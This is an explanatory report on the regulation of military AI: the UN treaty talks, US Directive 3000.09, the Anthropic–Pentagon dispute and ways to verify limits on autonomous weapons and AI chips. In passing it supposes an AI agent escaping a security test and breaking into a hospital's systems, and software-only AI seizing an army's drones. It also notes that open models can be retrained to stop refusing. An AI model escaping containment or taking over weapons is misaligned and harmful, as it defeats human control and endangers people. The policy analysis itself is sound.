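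The ban on targeting people would cover only weapons triggered by detecting a person, so a drone that recognises tanks could still kill their crews. It would outlaw Russell's swarm of tiny quadcopters and the ten drones that reportedly attacked everything they saw near Bakhmut. On a front without civilians, however, the ban would deprive an outnumbered army of a useful weapon and would mainly protect enemy soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

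UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons politically unacceptable and morally repugnant since 2018, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In 2023 he recommended that states conclude a treaty by 2026.

### What the draft text covers

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contains elements for a future agreement, including a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The definition covers a combination of at least one weapon and other technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

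The November 2024 version of the definition, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes, covered systems that "identify and/or select" a target. That might have included a drone whose pilot picks a truck and whose software then keeps recognising it. The new wording uses "and" instead of "and/or", so the pilot's choice probably puts the drone outside the definition.

| System | Does the September definition cover it? |
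| --- | --- |
| A drone that follows a truck its pilot has selected | Probably not |
| A V2U whose software selects targets | Yes |
| Maven, when a person approves each strike | Not by itself |
| Cloud software that sends targets directly to an autonomous weapon | Possibly, as a component |
| Software-only AI that attacks a power grid or deceives a missile crew | Almost certainly not |

Cloud software is the difficult case. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment the weapon could fire without, such as a weather station that helps a missile battery. The chair said the new wording means the same thing. The lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He argues that sensors and analysis software could now count as parts of a weapon merely because they can feed it targets, and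 that states might then have to review them under Article 36. He finds it unclear whether the diplomats intended this.

Even on Sari's reading, Maven falls outside the definition when a person approves each of its recommendations, because that person intervenes. The definition does not distinguish between a person who studies a recommendation for an hour and one who spends the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer described. The December draft asked states to reduce automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. The talks have therefore mostly left out the software that helped choose thousands of targets in Iran.

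Software-only AI falls outside the treaty's definition, which requires a weapon. If such an AI took over an army's autonomous drones, the treaty would cover the drones but could not bind the AI. Two requirements in the December draft might still help. States should make sure a system can't significantly change its own mission without a person involved, and that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable or destroy itself.

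The draft's bans add little to existing law. They forbid using autonomous weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law or using them to attack civilians, but both are already illegal. The ban on using a weapon whose effects its users can't anticipate and limit is more specific, but it also rests on current rules. The practical limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks would change more, though the draft says only that states "should" adopt them. By August 2026 the expert group had dropped a clause that would have limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, and the ICRC wants it restored.

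States also disagreed about the meaning of the words they had agreed on. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye declares that the references to human judgment and control create no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

### The vote in October and the conference in November

On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, in which every member state has a seat, adopted a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, an article from Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. The committee passes its resolutions on to the full Assembly.

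Such resolutions are not binding, and an "instrument" could be a set of voluntary guidelines. This probably explains why the vote was so much larger than other counts of support. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found 130 states that had at some point supported a binding agreement. Seventy-six states had backed negotiations on the expert group's text, and 70 of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its members. By the middle of the November conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

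Any of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision. Even if each member had an independent 1% chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only 28% of the time. Two military superpowers opposed this proposal from the start.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol (a treaty attached to the convention). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

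*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reported that the conference opened on 16 November and that Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the dispute was about the European Union's right to speak. The delegates never formally adopted an agenda and spent the week in informal meetings.

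The talks ended early on 21 November. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The agreement leaves open whether any new rules will be legally binding, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

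The change of verb may matter less than it seems. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which led to a binding treaty in 2024. Losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which Rauf says Russia insisted on removing, is probably more serious, because without it the mandate does not commit the talks to banning or restricting anything. The headline of Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) overstates the outcome, since the talks will continue for two more years.

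### Why governments disagree

The United States and Russia prefer open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter on the talks from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, American diplomats objected in 2025 that "human control" is a new term that states interpret differently, not a requirement of humanitarian law. They wanted the expert group to spell out existing law instead. They have a point, because a homing missile also leaves its user's control and few lawyers consider it illegal for that reason. But the different interpretations are also a reason to negotiate a definition.

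Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient and new rules would be premature, a position that was easier to believe when its ambassador could say such weapons were decades away. Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives a simpler reason for both countries' resistance, that they want more freedom to develop the weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Lex International, which also counts India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

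China's position is more ambiguous. It was not one of the five countries that voted against the October resolution, and it has said for years that it supports banning some autonomous weapons. But its papers to the CCW in 2018 and 2022 defined the unacceptable ones very narrowly. A weapon qualifies only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it starts and it can learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect. Hardly any existing weapon meets that definition, so a ban based on it would barely restrict China, whose factories could keep making drones that people can shut off.

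Austria, Belgium and Ireland are among the European countries pushing hardest for a treaty, and Norway wants strong prohibitions. In 2022, France, Germany and five other European states proposed banning weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons. Many European governments want to keep the talks in the CCW because the big military powers are members. Belgium warned before the conference that failing to agree on a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the convention. European states are also rearming against Russia, which gives them a reason to avoid a ban that Russia would ignore.

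Campaigners worry most about time. Stop Killer Robots fears that autonomous weapons will become too common to ban. Two years is a long time at the current pace of drone development, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, conceded that "diplomats are very slow". Stop Killer Robots had called a mandate without a specified outcome "a meaningless waste of resources" and wanted a one-year deadline, but that would not have removed Russia's veto.

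### Promises between Washington and Beijing

At a meeting in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping also affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise appeared in the two governments' written accounts of the meeting, not in a treaty. It covered the final decision but set no rules for warning systems or for software that recommends options to leaders.

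CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. If an American AI agent escaped from a security test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could use the channel to explain the accident before Beijing mistook it for an attack. Beijing would still have to believe the explanation, so the channel would work better if both sides had already used it for smaller incidents.

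Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that people should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Under the agreement as he described it, superintelligence should not act alone in major military operations. This presumably covers today's software too, because the White House says the two leaders had agreed in September to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI in general.

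Bessent's description leaves the important words undefined, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The first day of American strikes on Iran was a major operation, but people formally approved the targets, so it would probably have complied. An autonomous drone's attack on a single truck may be too small to count as "major". It is also unclear whether one approval would be enough for a swarm of 10,000 drones. As described, the agreement seems to forbid little that either country does now. It may be more useful later, as a promise that officials can cite when a general proposes to automate more.

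Other non-binding declarations cover more kinds of AI. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. It applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it covers software like Maven, which falls outside the CCW definition. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. States can agree to these declarations quickly because breaking them has no legal consequences. According to *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026), recent UN discussions have added another forum on military uses of AI.

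### A treaty without the great powers

The CCW could still produce a binding protocol by 2028, but only if Russia and the United States change their minds or the text becomes weak enough for them to accept. The convention's last protocol, on unexploded munitions left after a war, dates from 2003.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. After the convention's members agreed only on weak limits for landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban, and 122 signed it in December 1997. In February 2007, Norway began the "Oslo Process" on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and a treaty was ready 15 months later. Rauf told Deen that a similar process for autonomous weapons will depend on what the CCW produces in the next two years and whether the majority is willing to act.

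The General Assembly offers another way around a veto because it decides by vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week. The majority that voted in October could do the same for autonomous weapons, but it would first need a finished treaty. The CCW's work could therefore be useful even if the CCW never adopts the result.

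No vote can make a country join a treaty. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the landmine and cluster munition treaties. International trade in antipersonnel mines nevertheless dwindled, partly because the ban made them disreputable. But that stigma did not stop the United States from giving Ukraine antipersonnel mines in 2024, even though Ukraine had joined the ban. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the landmine treaty.

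Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise and give up than landmines. A landmine is easy to recognise, whereas a software update can make a piloted drone autonomous. Most armies could fight without landmines, but Ukraine and Russia use drones for most of their strikes and need autonomy to get past jamming. A treaty that banned only weapons that target people would require Ukraine and Russia to give up much less, since their drones could still target vehicles and guns. It would also be easier to agree on now, while few countries own such weapons, than after armies depend on them.

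## National rules and the limits set by AI suppliers

Until a treaty exists, each government decides what its autonomous weapons may do. The United States has published some of the most detailed rules, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. AI companies also set limits through their contracts, and in 2026 one company's limits led to a court fight with the Pentagon.

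### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive sets design requirements and determines which weapons need approval from senior officials. It does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as an official told Breaking Defense (2023).

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 never defines "appropriate levels of human judgment", but its design requirements partly show what the phrase means. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The directive doesn't require a person to look at each target, so all the human judgment can come before launch.

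The drone with no radio that hunts supply trucks would count as autonomous and need two approvals. Before formal development, three officials must agree: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before the drone enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The drone can't receive new instructions, so it would have to stop hunting when its time ran out. If engineers change its software substantially, or commanders want to use it in a very different environment, it needs both approvals again. Moving it from an empty front to a busy town, where most of its alarms could be false, ought to count as such a change.

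Semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone that follows a truck its pilot has selected, don't need these approvals. Neither do supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting down incoming missiles and drones. The second exemption covers only attacks on objects. The directive doesn't ban weapons that select people, but they have to go through the senior review.

The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons. It also doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, which probably includes Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain itself as a weapon system, which could close that gap. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

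The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the separate rules on testing or the law of war. But in the reviews, officials from outside the weapon's programme check that the testing was adequate, so a waiver could weaken testing in practice. A legislative provision in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days. The public may learn much less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson refused to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

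On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and then review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Annual reviews make sense for software that changes quickly, but they also give officials a regular opportunity to loosen the rules without asking Congress.

### China, Britain, Ukraine and the European Union

China has not published a comparable account of who approves its autonomous weapons. In a 2021 position paper it called for human control over weapons that use AI, but at the UN it has defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that its armed forces remain almost unrestricted.

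Britain's 2022 policy is closer to the American one. It rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", this wording lets the amount of control vary with the situation. A crew facing a salvo of missiles might only supervise their ship's guns, while an officer planning a strike in a city would have to examine the target.

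Ukraine has been more open about moving towards full autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov, who later became defence minister, said in 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step, and he has since described the tests in Crimea. A country under invasion has an obvious reason not to restrict its own weapons, particularly when Russia is testing similar ones.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. National security remains the responsibility of the member states. The exemption depends on how a system is used, not on who built it, so a company that sells the same image-recognition program to an army and a police force must follow the Act for the sale to the police. EU rules on high-risk AI therefore do not apply to a drone built only for war, though humanitarian law still does.

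### The American push for speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which calls for the department to have new frontier models within 30 days of their release, also set up a Barrier Removal Board. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the board can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. That exception does not cover Directive 3000.09, which is department policy.

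Trump's order to update the directive was part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting fast adoption first. The new memorandum's four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance includes making sure that AI is reliable and controllable, and that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of a system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, subject to waivers of up to a year.

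There is a strong case for approving models quickly. METR measured the length of tasks that models can complete as doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model that spent a year in testing would manage tasks only about a tenth as long as the newest model could, compared with about 83% as long after one month. Slow approval can also lead to deaths if it keeps a useful tool, such as a faster threat warning, from the people who need it.

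But a month allows only limited testing. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in *n* independent tests, the testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Ten experts who each ran eight tests a day would complete 1,760 in 22 working days. Even a perfect result would be consistent with an error rate of up to 0.17%, or about 22 mistakes across the roughly 13,000 targets struck in Iran. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble the war. A new version of the model would also need new tests.

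Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum neither identifies an office responsible for assurance nor directs any funding to it. This is a little unfair, because Trump gave the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods. But somebody still has to carry out the tests, and the administration's budget request would cut the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That cut is hard to reconcile with faster adoption from more suppliers.

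### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense bill that would put the directive's review process into law, so that neither the Barrier Removal Board nor a new defense secretary could change or remove it. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft would not ban autonomous weapons, and it calls on the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

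Some of its requirements are more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would need a way to intervene or take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. These records could make it much easier to establish who was responsible for an unlawful strike, if investigators could see them.

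The committee's draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. An AI could still pick the targets and recommend a strike, as long as a person decided to launch.

The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, but the bill was not yet law. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had differences to settle.

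The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it operating by 1 October 2027. Officials plan to consult Congress about the powers the command needs. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a memo that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported on in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

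### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of people in the United States.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the exceptions in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve them. He also objected to mass surveillance, arguing that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anybody's life and that the law had not caught up with this capability.

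Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, replied that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. The dispute was therefore more about whether a supplier could prohibit these uses than about whether the Pentagon planned them.

Hegseth had given Anthropic until 27 February to agree. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers one of his threats, which was to use a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. He also threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger to it.

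Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which is meant mainly for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still in use.

The government relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. On 1 May, the Pentagon cleared seven more suppliers for its most secret networks, for a total of eight, and so became much less dependent on any one supplier's conditions.

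In August, the San Francisco judge found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, the Washington court upheld the other by two to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continuing to integrate Claude into its systems a national security risk covered by the law. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's finding of "ample support" for the label. The court ruled on the Pentagon's legal powers, not on whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon.

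The September ruling supports restrictions on the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work. Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

### What the other companies allow

OpenAI dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, though it still publicly forbade using its models to develop weapons. It announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic and listed similar limits, including no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract language it published barred its models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop, so that clause may forbid very little, and the Pentagon could weaken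 it further by rewriting the directive.

OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud. This may be the more effective limit because it keeps the models off a drone's onboard chip, but it doesn't stop cloud software from sending targets to a weapon over a network.

In 2018, the year it left Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025 and now refers more generally to human oversight, international law and human rights. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. In February 2026, xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for its work on classified systems.

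These changes all went in the same direction. Competition for contracts probably explains part of this, and a sincere belief that democracies need the technology may too. Anthropic's experience gives the other suppliers another reason not to ask for strict limits.

### Should a company be able to limit an army?

A supplier may know better than its customer where a product fails. If a parachute maker states a weight limit, nobody accuses it of taking over military policy. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was partly that AI was not reliable enough for them. But the Pentagon can run its own tests and may reasonably accept a risk in war that the supplier would not, so this argument for supplier limits is strongest when the Pentagon hasn't done the testing.

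Companies can also refuse uses that are legal but dangerous. Terms that allow "any lawful use" protect people only as much as the law does, and no American statute requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. Forethought's work on coups gives another reason why several people and organisations should be able to refuse. If machines replace soldiers who might disobey an illegal order, a supplier's refusal could restore a little of the lost protection.

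One objection to limits set by suppliers is that voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. A company that can veto a use it finds immoral could also veto one because it dislikes a war or wants to please a foreign customer. With eight suppliers, the military could also face eight sets of rules. During a missile attack, an officer can't stop to ask a lawyer whether a supervised defensive gun counts as a "fully autonomous weapon" under one contract but not another.

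The ability to switch off a model during a battle is a separate problem, and the government has the better argument here. Soldiers could die if a service stopped because of a contract dispute, even if the company was right, so the memorandum is reasonable to require that no supplier can do this. But a company can refuse some uses before it signs a contract without keeping the ability to switch the model off later. The government can then buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did in May. If the government instead punishes a company for the conditions it asks for, other suppliers become less likely to report honestly what their models can't do.

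Refusals by individual companies will rarely stop a determined government, because it needs only one supplier to accept. If each of eight suppliers had an independent 80% chance of refusing a certain use, the chance that all eight would refuse is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A supplier may also be unable to check what its customer does, as Microsoft found with Unit 8200. A law would bind every supplier and the Pentagon, so Congress is better placed to set lasting limits. Until it acts, contracts are one of the few outside constraints on how the military uses these models.

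### Models that anyone can download

A company that publishes its model's parameters cannot refuse customers, watch for misuse or close accounts when people run their own copies. Its licence may forbid military use, but to enforce this the company would have to find the violator and persuade a court to act, which has little chance of succeeding against a foreign army. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests, often for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

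In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from a leading military research academy, had used one of Meta's early Llama models to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited this use and the company called it unauthorised, but Meta had no practical way to take the model back.

Even the inventor of a technique can't control its later use. Joseph Redmon, who created the original YOLO object detector, said in 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military applications and the threat to privacy. Others continued the work, and Russia's V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, a later version he did not write.

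Limits on frontier models do little to restrict drones like the V2U, which can find targets with much smaller programs. The limits matter more for work that requires the most capable models, such as analysing the communications of a whole population or planning a campaign. Even if every closed supplier refused such work, the delay would last only until open-weight models became good enough to do it.

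## How limits on military and superintelligent AI could be checked

If the CCW talks produce a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2028, each member will want to know whether the others are obeying it. This will be hard to check, mainly because a software change alone can turn a drone that needs a pilot's order to attack into one that attacks by itself. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote that the conversion could be as simple as flipping a switch in the software. They considered it virtually impossible to prove that a program contains no such switch, and they expected armies to refuse to let inspectors look for one. An army that did agree could load different software after the inspectors left.

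### Sixty drones from a warehouse

Inspectors can check a large stock of weapons by examining a small random sample. If 5% of an army's 100,000 drones break the rules, the chance that 60 randomly chosen drones are all legal is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so inspecting 60 finds at least one violation about 95% of the time. That chance depends heavily on the share of drones that break the rules and on the inspectors' ability to recognise a violation, but hardly at all on the size of the stock.

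| Share of drones that break the rules | Chance of finding one among 60, if inspectors recognise every violation | If they recognise one violation in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 95% | 26% |
| 1% | 45% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.6% |

Inspectors could examine all 100,000 drones and find nothing if the army removes the forbidden software the night before. The sample also excludes any drones the army has not declared.

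An inspector who found a drone with no means of communication, like the V2Us that Ukraine recovered in late 2025, would know that no pilot could steer it to a target. A treaty could therefore require every armed drone to carry a working communication link. But a drone with a link can also have software that lets it attack without an order.

### Records of who ordered each attack

Gubrud and Altmann, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed checking attacks afterwards. When an operator ordered an attack, the control station would save the video on the screen, a view of the operator's hands, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The army would keep this record. A device with a published design, which they call a "glass box", would store the time and a hash of the record. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single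 bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.

The station also sends the code to a glass box on the weapon, which logs when the weapon fires. The order must come before the shot, and the code on the weapon shows that the weapon was in contact with the station. Inspectors collect the codes on routine visits. Months later, when the details no longer matter to the fighting, they can ask for the full record of an attack and check that it still matches its code.

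Inspectors could choose which attacks to check at random or because something looked suspicious. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) gives two examples of suspicious behaviour, a reaction too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. If one operator can handle ten drones, an attack by 1,000 drones should have left records from about 100 operators.

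This method avoids the main problem with the warehouse inspection, which is that the army can change a drone's software. Inspectors would notice if the army changed a record. If 5% of the recorded attacks had no human order, inspectors who checked 60 randomly chosen records would find at least one such attack about 95% of the time.

Inspectors can't sample attacks that nobody recorded, though. They would need wreckage or witnesses to learn that an unregistered drone had struck, and would then have to work out whose it was. Even for recorded attacks, a matching hash shows only that nobody altered the record later. The operator might still have approved every target the software suggested. If the operator spent only 20 seconds on each target, the video would show it, so the records could also help investigators look for automation bias.

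The method suits large, reusable drones better than the ones that do most of the fighting in Ukraine, because those explode and destroy any glass box on board. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before impact, but jamming may prevent this. He considers the cost negligible compared with that of developing the weapons. A $25 device would add 5% to the price of a $500 drone. An army that uses 2 million of them a year could afford the extra $50 million, but registering and inspecting that many drones during a war would be much harder.

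Altmann acknowledges that ways of cheating need more study. In 2024 he still hoped for a ban before armies came to depend on autonomous weapons, but warned that the chance might disappear within a few years. Both sides in Ukraine now have a strong reason to use weapons that work without a link to an operator, so that chance has probably shrunk.

### Counting, testing and export controls

A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and the attachment points under a wing. But around 40 countries already have large armed drones and are unlikely to give them up.

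Governments could instead limit the number of drones, as a 1990 treaty limited tanks and artillery in Europe, but drones would be harder to count. Tanks are large and slow to build, whereas Ukraine was building more than 5,000 drones a day in 2024. Soldiers can also turn a shop-bought camera drone into a weapon by attaching a grenade.

Inspectors can estimate a drone's range and payload from its engine, fuel tank and battery, but designers can trade one for the other. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an export agreement among 35 countries, applies its strictest rules to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. A Shahed can fly much farther than that, but those rules don't cover it because its usual warhead weighs only about 50 kg. Iran, which developed the Shahed, also isn't a member. Limiting range would reduce the area a drone could search, but a short-range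 drone can still choose its own targets.

Observers could also attend tests. European states already observe some of one another's military exercises, and an observer at a drone test could ask the crew to cut the radio link to see whether the drone still attacks. The result would apply only to the software used in that test. Effective autonomous weapons require large-scale testing, which Gubrud and Altmann expect to be difficult to conceal. They are probably right about peacetime, but a country at war can test its drones in combat.

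Export controls don't require inspectors in the other country. They have worked badly for drones because the onboard computers are cheap civilian products that Russia keeps obtaining. They have done much more to restrict China's production of large AI chips, because making those chips requires rare and expensive machines.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose verifying a ban by combining attack records with site inspections and ordinary spying. They argue that no country in the treaty would then think the uncertain benefits of cheating were worth the risk of exposure. But a country that expected to lose a war without autonomous drones might well decide to take that risk.

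### Counting chips instead of weapons

With software-only AI, inspectors have no weapon to count, and the owner can copy the system to another country in minutes. But the system needs chips, and training it takes far more of them than running one copy. At the rate used earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips, because secret data centres would be difficult to find. This is feasible partly because very few factories can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips leaving each factory and compare the total with the number in declared data centres. They would also have to examine chips reported as broken. Otherwise, if a country had a million chips and 5% were expected to fail each year, the owners could report 50,000 working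 chips as scrap, more than enough for that training run.

Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing what the chips are being used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations but let people keep using existing models. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about five years to reach the training limit.

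Under the draft, inspectors could get some clues from a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic. They could also limit the speed of the links between chips, which slows training much more than ordinary use. Chips that train a model together must regularly combine their updates. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full update is about 200 gigabytes and takes 160 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, but an AI data centre might combine updates every few seconds. By contrast, 10,000 copies answering users at 20 tokens a second produce less than a megabyte of text per second in total.

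Developers can get around a limit like this by combining updates less often. If each group of chips works alone for 500 steps of five seconds, a 160-second exchange adds only 6% to the time. With a link 100 times slower, the exchange would take more than four hours, and the whole run would take about seven times as long. That link could still carry users' text. Inspectors would therefore have to keep adjusting the limit as training methods changed.

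Reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results, is harder to detect because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, just as they do for customers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that training methods differ in how much capability they add for the same amount of computing, so a limit on computing is an imprecise limit on capability. The limit can also be too high. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier. A treaty that monitored only larger runs would have missed them.

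Even good monitoring of chips would reveal little about military use, because a model that ranks targets and one that ranks job applications can put a similar load on a server. Monitoring is therefore better suited to limiting how capable models become than to controlling how armies use them.

### Checking without exposing secrets

A government that lets inspectors see how its chips are used risks showing a rival how good its training methods are. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) compares this with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, where they might spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

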